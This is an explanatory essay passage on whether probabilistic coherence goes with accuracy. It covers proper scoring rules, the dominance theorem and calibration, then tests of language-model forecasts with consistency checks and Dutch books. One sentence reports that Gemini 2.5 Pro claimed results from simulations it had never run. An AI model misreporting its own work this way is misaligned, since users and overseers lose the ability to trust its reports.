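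Using several methods to make decisions can also cause incoherence. In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper carefully compares two cereals, chooses muesli and then keeps buying it out of habit. The muesli boxes gradually shrink and their price rises. One week the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola, which conflicts with the previous week's choice because neither cereal has changed since then. A shopper who judged by quality alone would have stayed consistent, but would have kept buying muesli after it became the worse buy.

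For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is provably more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. Thorstad's argument is compatible with this, because the proof compares finished sets of beliefs and ignores the effort needed to reach them. His examples show how the trade-off can arise, but not how common it is. Where it arises, learning from results could strengthen an inconsistent habit. The car buyer would be pleased with the safer cars, and would discover the cycle only by facing all three choices.

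### Coherent people as forecasters

Other evidence suggests that coherence and accuracy often go together. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) tested whether a group's average judgement improves when its more coherent members are given more weight.

In the first of their two datasets, 58 students judged statements on 60 topics. For example, they gave probabilities that the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one or the other. Suppose a student answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The first two add up to 0.9, so the third is too low. The nearest coherent answers are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. The distance between the two sets, the square root of the summed squared changes, is about 0.17 and serves as the measure of incoherence, d. One of the weighting formulas was

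weight = e^(−βd),

where a higher β penalises incoherence more. With β = 10, this student would get a weight of about 0.18, and a fully coherent student would get 1.

Coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with a simple average. The reduction was up to 38.0% in the second dataset, in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size. Collins and colleagues had already replaced everyone's answers with the nearest coherent ones, so the gain came from identifying better judges rather than from repairing their answers.

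Earlier studies mostly found weak links between individuals' coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues reply that some influential studies had too few participants and used a coherence score in which errors in opposite directions cancelled out. More recently, *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) also concluded that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate.

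The most accurate forecasters also seem to be relatively coherent. In forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community, thousands of people predicted political events, and the organisers named the top 2% each year "superforecasters". In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates problems that tested, for example, whether they updated probabilities correctly. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups.

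### Cause or shared skill

Coherence can directly cause accuracy when a task consists of combining given information. In the turtle problems, Bayes' theorem gives the exact answer, so anyone who applied it correctly was both coherent and accurate.

In the general-knowledge task, students were coherent mostly because they knew the answers. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1, which is coherent even if the student has never heard of the addition rule. Coherence weighting worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were together. Students who knew the answer could be consistent without remembering their earlier responses, while students who were guessing could keep adjacent answers consistent but were less likely to remember a guess from 60 questions earlier.

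If coherence reflected a general skill, a person's coherence on some questions should predict their accuracy on others. In the general-knowledge task, it did so only weakly, and hardly at all when related statements appeared together. It predicted accuracy better in the turtle task, where every problem required similar reasoning.

People can also be coherent without knowing anything. Four participants in the turtle study answered 50% to every question, which was coherent but typically wrong by about 25 percentage points. When the formula strongly favoured coherence, adding more people could make a group less accurate because it was more likely to include one of these four. Simple coherence checks may also fail to separate good forecasters from average ones. FutureSearch, which studies AI forecasting, reports that these checks catch only very bad forecasters and that leading AI agents rarely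 fail them.

Superforecasters have other advantages that could explain both their accuracy and their coherence. Mellers and colleagues note that they were more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster, answered more questions, updated their predictions more often and worked in teams that shared information. The ordinary forecasters in the comparison worked alone and had no training in probability. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. The tournaments gave superforecasters repeated feedback on their predictions, which may have made them more coherent as a by-product. But the organisers selected them for accuracy, and the comparison cannot show whether they were already more coherent at the start.

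## How proper scoring rules penalise incoherence

Forecasting tournaments and AI training both use formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into a score. The formula is usually a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. The rule scores each forecast against its outcome, regardless of whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Even so, for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would have scored better whatever happened.

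### The Brier score and the log score

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of x. The Brier score is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it does not. The log score is −ln x if it rains and −ln(1 − x) if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's total is the sum of their scores on all the claims. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. The pretraining loss is also a log score.

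To see that both rules are proper, let p be the probability the forecaster really holds. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is lowest when x = p. The expected log score is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and its slope as x changes is

(x − p) / (x(1 − x)).

The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so this score is also lowest when x = p.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of someone who thinks an event has a 0.6 chance. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, and exaggerating to 0.65 worsens it to 0.2425. If the score used absolute error instead of squared error, exaggerating would improve the expected score from 0.48 to 0.47.

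An improper rule like this can favour incoherence. In a race between three equally good horses, a coherent forecaster who gives each a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3 whichever horse wins. Someone who gives all three a probability of 0 has a total error of 1, although one of them must win. The Brier score reverses this order, giving the coherent forecast 0.67 and the incoherent one 1.

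### The dominance theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. One error will be 0.4 and the other 0.6, so the Brier score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The second forecast dominates the first, meaning it scores better in every outcome.

Predd and colleagues proved that, for every continuous proper scoring rule and every finite list of claims, any incoherent forecast scores worse than some coherent forecast in every possible outcome. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast scores at least as well in every outcome. De Finetti had begun this line of work with the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a more general version, which also covers scores that do not add up the results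 for separate claims.

Philosophers use both this theorem and the Dutch book argument to defend the probability axioms. The theorem shows that a forecaster with incoherent probabilities does worse than necessary every time someone scores the conflicting claims together, even if no bookmaker exploits the incoherence.

### Why the nearest coherent forecast scores better

The proof is easiest to see on a graph that shows the forecast as a point, with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs.

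The nearest coherent forecast to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path between them meets the line of coherent forecasts at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either outcome is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5) plus the squared distance from there to the outcome. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast, called projection, therefore reduces the squared distance to either outcome by exactly 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

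With more claims, the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the possible outcomes, and together they form a flat-sided shape with no dents. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of this shape improves its Brier score by at least the squared distance moved, and sometimes by more. Predd and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives 0.95 to one event and only 0.55 to another that must happen if the first does. The events could be heavy rain and rain of any kind, and the nearest coherent forecast gives 0.75 to both. People made the same mistake about Reagan's policies.

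| Weather | Brier score of 0.95 / 0.55 | Brier score of 0.75 / 0.75 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The penalty falls by that amount in two cases and by more in the third.

The same argument works for the log score if the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces squared distance as the measure of separation. In the first example, changing the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 improves the log score from 1.427 to 1.386.

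These reductions in loss also provide a natural measure of incoherence. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines it as the loss separating a set of beliefs from the nearest coherent set. A forecaster who moves only halfway to coherence, to 0.55 and 0.55, has a Brier score of 0.505, which is already three quarters of the full reduction. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy, although being less incoherent is not equivalent to being more accurate.

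A forecaster can repair conflicts among its probabilities a few at a time. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes an algorithm that makes small groups of related forecasts coherent, one group after another. The Brier score improves whichever events occur, even if the full set never becomes coherent. Selection that works in small steps therefore won't get stuck on incoherent forecasts, at least when it can change the probabilities freely.

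### How small the penalty can be

A guaranteed loss may still be tiny. Let q be the true probability of rain, and suppose a forecaster gives a to rain and b to no rain. The expected Brier score is

2q(1 − q) + (a − q)² + (b − (1 − q))².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the weather, so no forecaster can avoid it. The other two are the squared errors in the forecaster's probabilities. If rain has a probability of 0.3, four forecasts compare as follows.

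| Rain / no rain | Coherent? | Expected Brier score | Excess over the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.70 | Yes | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.32 / 0.72 | No | 0.4208 | 0.0008 |
| 0.32 / 0.68 | Yes | 0.4208 | 0.0008 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | Yes | 1.14 | 0.72 |

The coherent forecast of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain loses 900 times as much on average, relative to the ideal forecast of 0.3 and 0.7, as the incoherent 0.32 and 0.72. The coherent forecast of 0.32 and 0.68 loses the same amount on average as the incoherent one, because each probability is off by 0.02 and only the size of the errors affects the average. But the incoherent forecast scores worse than the ideal by 0.0008 every day, while 0.32 and 0.68 scores better than the ideal on rainy days and worse on dry ones.

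If the probabilities assigned to a claim and its denial have a sum that differs from 1 by s, the guaranteed Brier loss is usually s²/2. The loss is 0.02 when the sum is 1.2 but only 0.00005 when the sum is 1.01. The pressure to remove an inconsistency therefore weakens as the inconsistency shrinks, and a learner with limited capacity may gain more by correcting a large error elsewhere.

The log score penalises incoherence more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the guaranteed log-score loss from the probabilities assigned to a claim and its denial. The loss is about 0.010 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. The Brier score penalises both pairs equally, by 0.005, because each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1.

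A proper scoring rule guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If rain has a 10% chance, for instance, a forecaster who always says 0.1% gets a better expected Brier score than one who always says 25%, but a worse expected log score.

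### What dominance leaves open

A proper scoring rule scores only the probabilities a forecaster is asked to give. If a forecaster is asked only for the probability of rain, 0.6 is coherent, and the rule doesn't penalise a conflicting opinion about dry weather. If the claims being scored are logically unrelated, every combination of outcomes is possible, so any probabilities between 0 and 1 are coherent.

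Asking related questions on different occasions weakens the guarantee. Suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the forecaster must give a probability for rain or for no rain. A forecaster who answers 0.6 whichever question comes up gets a penalty of 0.16 when the event asked about happens, which beats the 0.25 from answering 0.5. The incoherent forecaster still loses by 0.01 a day on average, but not on every day.

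Forecasters who can choose their questions could also improve their scores without improving their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who gives 0.5 to rain and has no opinion about its denial has a total Brier score of 0.25, half that of someone who gives 0.5 to both. Taking the average instead of the total does not solve the problem, because a person whose only opinion is a credence of 1 in a logical truth would then have a perfect score.

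Even when both questions are scored, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total score. If it rains, changing 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 worsens the score on the rain question from 0.16 to 0.25 and improves the score on the other from 0.36 to 0.25. A test that included only the rain question would show the change as making the forecast worse. Paleka and colleagues made language models' forecasts more consistent with the models' answers to related questions without making the forecasts more accurate, and this result is therefore compatible with the theorem.

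Dominance also does not determine which coherent forecast to adopt. Every coherent forecast that gives rain a probability between about 0.491 and 0.509 dominates the forecast of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. If the true probability of rain is 0.3, all of these are poor forecasts. The ideal forecast, 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain, does not dominate the incoherent one because it scores 0.98 on rainy days, worse than the incoherent forecast.

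The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and assigns probability 0.7 to heads but 0.6 to tails. Under the Brier score, every forecast that dominates this one gives heads a probability other than 0.7. Switching to a dominating forecast would therefore mean abandoning the one credence that matches the evidence.

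The objection is weaker against a learner who sees many tosses, because such a learner minimises the average loss and does not need to win on every toss. The average loss on heads is already at its minimum at 0.7, and the average loss on tails falls until the probability assigned to tails reaches 0.3. Like the novice weather forecaster, the learner becomes coherent as a by-product of reducing the average loss.

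These arguments assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether a claim is true. If someone gives the claim a credence of 0.8 and its denial 0.1, the mind-reader makes the claim true, and the Brier score is 0.05. For any other credences, the mind-reader makes the claim false if its credence is above 0.5 and true otherwise, so the error on the claim alone adds at least 0.25 to the score. Selection by score would therefore favour the incoherent forecast in this contrived case.

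### Calibration as a local optimum

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 40% probability happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, showed that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no fixed rule for changing its outputs, such as replacing every 0.8 with 0.7, would lower its expected loss under a proper scoring rule. Machine-learning researchers call these scoring rules proper losses.

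The proof considers each output separately. Suppose it rains on 70% of the days when a predictor gives a 0.8 probability of rain. Replacing 0.8 with 0.7 on those days lowers their average Brier score by (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. If it had rained on 80% of them, replacing 0.8 with any other single number would have raised the score.

Calibration is a much weaker condition than having the lowest possible loss. Suppose half of all days are cloudy, with a 60% chance of rain, and the rest are clear, with no chance of rain. A predictor that assigns rain a 30% probability every day is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. One that assigns 60% on cloudy days and 0% on clear days scores 0.12, which is better. No adjustment to the first predictor's outputs can produce the second's, because it would change 30% to the same number every day. The first predictor is therefore only a local optimum,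 in the sense that adjusting its outputs without further information cannot improve its average score.

Real predictors are rarely perfect, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. It allows only gradual adjustments, in which the corrections to two outputs never differ by more than the outputs themselves do. Let G be the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve, and let C be the smooth calibration error, a measure that is zero only for perfect calibration. Then

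C² ≤ G ≤ 2C.

For example, if no gradual adjustment can improve the score by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for the log score when the adjustments apply to ln(x/(1 − x)) instead of the probability x. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the relation to predictions with more than two possible outcomes, which matters for the calibration of language models.

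Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration if the predictor cannot make the adjustments that calibration requires. Logistic regression, for example, fits a single S-shaped curve. Błasiok and colleagues describe a case in which the true probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 as the input increases. The S-shaped curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated, even though a flat curve at 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

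A deep neural network is more flexible, because a few extra layers can make a gradual adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network will already have made any easy improvement of this kind, but they did not prove that ordinary training achieves this. They also stress that the loss must be low on new data. Some earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were poorly calibrated on new images. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) later used the same relation to prove a guarantee of low calibration error for training with an added penalty on model complexity.

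A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still give incoherent answers to different questions. Suppose the predictor that always gives rain 30% is also asked about dry weather, and gives 40% on cloudy days and 100% on clear ones. Every number is calibrated, because the events happen 30%, 40% and 100% of the time. Yet the two answers are incoherent every day, adding up to 70% on cloudy days and 130% on clear ones. Projecting each pair of answers onto the line where they add up to 100% would improve the predictor's total Brier score by 0.045 a day. Adjusting each answer without using the other cannot achieve this, because the right correction to the 30% depends on the other answer.

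## What next-token training makes coherent

The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule for predictions of the next token, but it never compares a forecast of rain with the weather. Whether pretraining makes a model's probabilities coherent therefore depends on whether we mean the probabilities it assigns to texts or the ones it states in the texts it writes.

### The probability of a text and the probabilities it states

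The last operation in a language model's network converts its scores for the possible next tokens into positive probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model continues "The coin landed" with "heads" at 0.6 and "tails" at 0.4. After "heads" it gives 0.5 to "again" and 0.5 to a full stop, and after "tails" it always stops. The three possible texts have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. The probability that the text reports heads is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

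The same addition works for any set of texts, so the distribution obeys the probability axioms whatever weights the network has. Even an untrained network with random weights is coherent in this sense, so this coherence comes from the network's design rather than from selection.

Next-token training treats the number in "a 60% chance of rain" like any other token, and the loss depends on how well the model predicts what people wrote. Suppose the training text contains many answers to two questions, how likely it is to rain tomorrow and how likely it is to stay dry. For both questions, 80% of people wrote "60%" and the rest wrote "40%". The model minimises its loss by giving "60%" a probability of 0.8 after each question, for an average loss of 0.50 per answer, but its two answers then most often add up to 120%. If it instead gave "40%" a probability of 0.8 after the question about dry weather,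 its answers would usually add up to 100%, but its average loss on that question would rise to 1.33.

The numbers within a text are usually consistent too. If a weather report gives a 30% chance of rain and also states the chance of dry weather, the second number will usually be 70%, and a model that has read the first can predict the second by subtraction. Next-token training should therefore encourage consistency within a document, to the extent that people's documents are consistent. It gives much less reason to expect consistency between separate documents.

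The axioms also do not relate the probability a model assigns to sentences in one order to the probability it assigns to the same sentences in another order. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models that had only been pretrained. In one example, a text names either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as the writer's favourite author, then adds a remark about preferring social observers. The researchers measured how much more probable the remark is after Austen's name than after Shakespeare's. By Bayes' theorem, putting the remark first should multiply the odds of Austen against Shakespeare by the same factor.

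Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the required and the actual change in log odds ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Every model changed its odds too little. For the Qwen model, evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 would typically multiply them by about 2. Larger models came closer to Bayes' theorem, which suggests that this kind of coherence improves as a by-product of better prediction. However, the improvement across saved versions of the same models from different stages of training was not statistically significant. A perfect predictor of human text might not pass the test either, because people may put the same sentences in different orders for different reasons.

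### Calibrated answers from base models

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Apple researchers test whether base models, which have gone through pretraining and no later stage, are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, although their training loss scores only token predictions. The researchers had each model answer the same question 50 times, sampling each token from the model's own probabilities. They then grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence in that answer, and likewise at other confidence levels.

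The explanation builds on the result that a predictor is calibrated when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its top answer on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less probable and every other answer slightly more probable. Reducing its confidence to 60% would lower the part of the loss that depends on whether the top answer is right from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. The study proves that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no reweighting of this kind would lower its loss. It then assumes that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement.

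However, a language model can apply the reweighting only one token at a time. To make Paris less likely as its final answer, it may have to change the probability of opening with "The" or "It's", before it has named any city. To do this, it needs an internal estimate of how likely each opening is to lead to its most likely answer. The study proves that if the model has these estimates, the adjustment requires only a small extra calculation. Base models should therefore be calibrated when they can predict the distribution of their own answers before writing the first token, even if they cannot predict the correct answer.

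The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contain mathematics problems, which are school-level in GSM8K and mostly competition-level in OpenMathInstruct-2. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for earlier models.

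Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a full sentence, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were correct. The smallest did about as well as the largest, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen models. Each add-on had to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the answers its own model would eventually give. The model was well calibrated where this was easy to learn and poorly calibrated where it was hard. The difficulty came mostly from the model reasoning at length before answering.

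The argument still rests on the unproved assumption about pretraining, and it applies only to questions that resemble the training text. According to the study, it should fail on questions about common misconceptions, where human writers are often wrong in the same way. It covers only the confidence in the most common answer, because calibration across all possible answers would require more adjustments than a model could learn.

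Semantic calibration also does not make the answers to different questions coherent, for the same reason that a calibrated rain forecast can conflict with a calibrated forecast of dry weather. The shares of the 50 answers to one question must add up to 100%, but they can be inconsistent with the shares for a related question.

### What later training and reasoning change

After pretraining, developers tune models to follow instructions, and many of the tuned models in the study were overconfident. The clearest comparison was between three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version was well calibrated. A second version, trained to imitate example answers using the same log loss as pretraining, was fairly well calibrated. A third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that judges preferred, and it was much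 less well calibrated.

Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives each answer at those rates, it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of attempts. If it always gives the first answer, it is right in 60%. The reward therefore pushes its measured confidence in the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is still only 60% likely to be right. Log loss would penalise this change heavily, because it grows without limit as the probability assigned to the true answer approaches zero.

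Stated confidence can also become less reliable. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about future events and give a probability with each answer. When they rewarded accuracy alone, its probabilities scored worse than if it had always stated zero confidence. Adding a Brier score to the reward corrected this and made the answers more accurate.

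Step-by-step reasoning disrupts semantic calibration in a different way. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers, the measured confidence is 60% even though the most common answer is correct. The model cannot correct for this at the start because it cannot yet predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems.

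Reasoning can nevertheless make the probabilities a model states more coherent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. They gave each model the starting probabilities, the chance of every result and the results so far, and asked it to update the probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true class averaged over 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian calculator that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the calculator. In a harder version that had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it also matched the calculator.

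### Consistency checks on stated forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built on a 2023 study by Lukas Fluri and others, which found that OpenAI's GPT-4 failed simple consistency checks, such as whether its probabilities for a claim and its denial added up to 1. Paleka and colleagues took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, generated logically related questions, and asked the models each one separately. They compared the answers using ten checks. A model failed a check if its violation was at least as serious as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial.

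The table shows six of the checks and how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed them. The correlations are between the size of models' violations and their Brier scores. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more consistent models were more accurate.

| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures, site questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
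|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its denial add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question changes nothing | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | A claim is no likelier than what it implies | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" fits the separate probabilities | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" fits the separate probabilities | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

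Across all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for questions from the news. The conditional check predicted accuracy best. The negation check was useful on one set of questions but misleading on the other, so a single check can be a poor measure of overall coherence.

### Dutch books against fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replaced separate checks with one measure that detects every inconsistency in a set of answers. They treat the model's stated probabilities as betting prices and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to event i, and let bᵢ be the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The guaranteed profit is

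max over b of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner minimum is the trader's profit in the worst outcome, and the outer maximum is taken over the stakes, so the formula gives the largest profit the trader can guarantee. The limit on total stakes stops the trader from multiplying this profit by betting more. We can compute it with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. The guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

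The forecasts concerned a stock's next-day return, divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 trading days. The researchers split this number, z, into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges form 14 events, each covering one, two or three of them. In each session, a model received the past 60 returns and answered one question, with no record of its other answers.

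In one particularly incoherent case, a model assigned probability 0.4000 to z lying between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to z lying between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to z lying between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, a trader can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the trader keeps a third of the difference, or 0.0111. To restore coherence, at least one of the probabilities must change by at least 0.0111, and it is enough to raise the two lower ones and reduce the highest by that amount.

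Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Betting against its forecasts gave an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, of which rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005. The average was 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, so making its forecasts coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average.

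The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because daily returns are so hard to predict. If z followed a bell curve, even a forecaster who knew the curve exactly would score about 0.205 on these events. Most of every model's score therefore reflects uncertainty in the market, and the narrow range does not mean that the models would be equally accurate about more predictable things. Models that ranked higher for coherence still tended to rank higher for accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

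### Related questions, separate sessions and irrelevant remarks

Questions with more logical connections exposed more incoherence. For pairs of stocks, Andrews and Sarkar asked about each stock separately and then about all 16 combinations of their ranges. Including the combinations raised the guaranteed profit measured for GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the original test. Adding questions can't reduce the inconsistency found, so they also compared lists of equal length. The profit was higher by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days when the questions about combinations covered every way one of the single events could happen.

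The model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself and then use its judgement made it much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also increased the guaranteed profit, although the headline might have been useful for the forecast.

Irrelevant remarks had some of the largest effects on coherence. In some sessions the person asking mentioned having had coffee, or that their phone battery was at 70%. In others they said they felt optimistic about the stock, or that they knew little about forecasting but guessed the probability was around 70%. Most of these remarks significantly increased incoherence, and the guess and the optimism increased it the most, about tenfold.

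An optimistic remark might reasonably change a forecast, but it should change all the related probabilities together. In separate sessions, the same remark can affect each answer differently. For instance, a person's guess of 70% might pull the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 70%, and if both reached it, they would add up to 140%.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time, and averaging the answers helped only modestly. But when they put all 14 questions in one session, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding could produce.

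Filbry and colleagues found the same pattern with questions about politics, economics, technology and society. They tested three models on three requirements: probabilities for a full set of alternatives should add up to 1, an event should be at least as likely as anything that implies it, and different descriptions of one event should get the same probability. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and requirement. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

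These models can evidently apply the addition rule when they see the relevant numbers together. We would expect this if training on text encouraged consistency mainly within a document, but all the models had also gone through later training, so the experiments cannot show which stage was responsible. A Dutch book across sessions therefore shows only that the model does not use one fixed set of probabilities for every answer. The model might still reject the losing bets if it saw them together.

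### Whether accuracy brings coherence

Part of the correlation between coherence and accuracy follows from the Brier score itself. Moving forecasts to the nearest coherent set improves their total score by at least the square of the distance moved. For Mistral Small 3.2, that distance is at least 0.199 on average, so the improvement is at least 0.199² = 0.04 over 14 events, or 0.003 per event. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.019. Incoherence can therefore directly explain some of the difference in accuracy, without any shared cause.

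General ability probably explains some of the rest. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of their correlation to better models being better at both tasks. They also compared the forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for questions from the news. Both are somewhat lower than the correlations with consistency, so the ability MMLU measures may not be the whole explanation. However, the comparison included few models, and the differences are small.

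A training experiment is better evidence than a comparison between models. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. The reward depended on each forecast's accuracy and did not compare forecasts with one another. The trained model was more accurate and better calibrated on new questions. The researchers then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on it, using questions about events up to 2028.

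| Check | Average violation before | Average violation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

Training for accuracy thus made the model somewhat more coherent overall, as a by-product, but it made the simplest inconsistency, negation, worse. A second measure of violations, based on a statistical test, improved by only 4% overall and also got worse for negation. This was one training run on a small model, using reinforcement learning with a proper score for forecasts of real events. Pretraining scores predictions of text, so its effect on stated probabilities may well be weaker.

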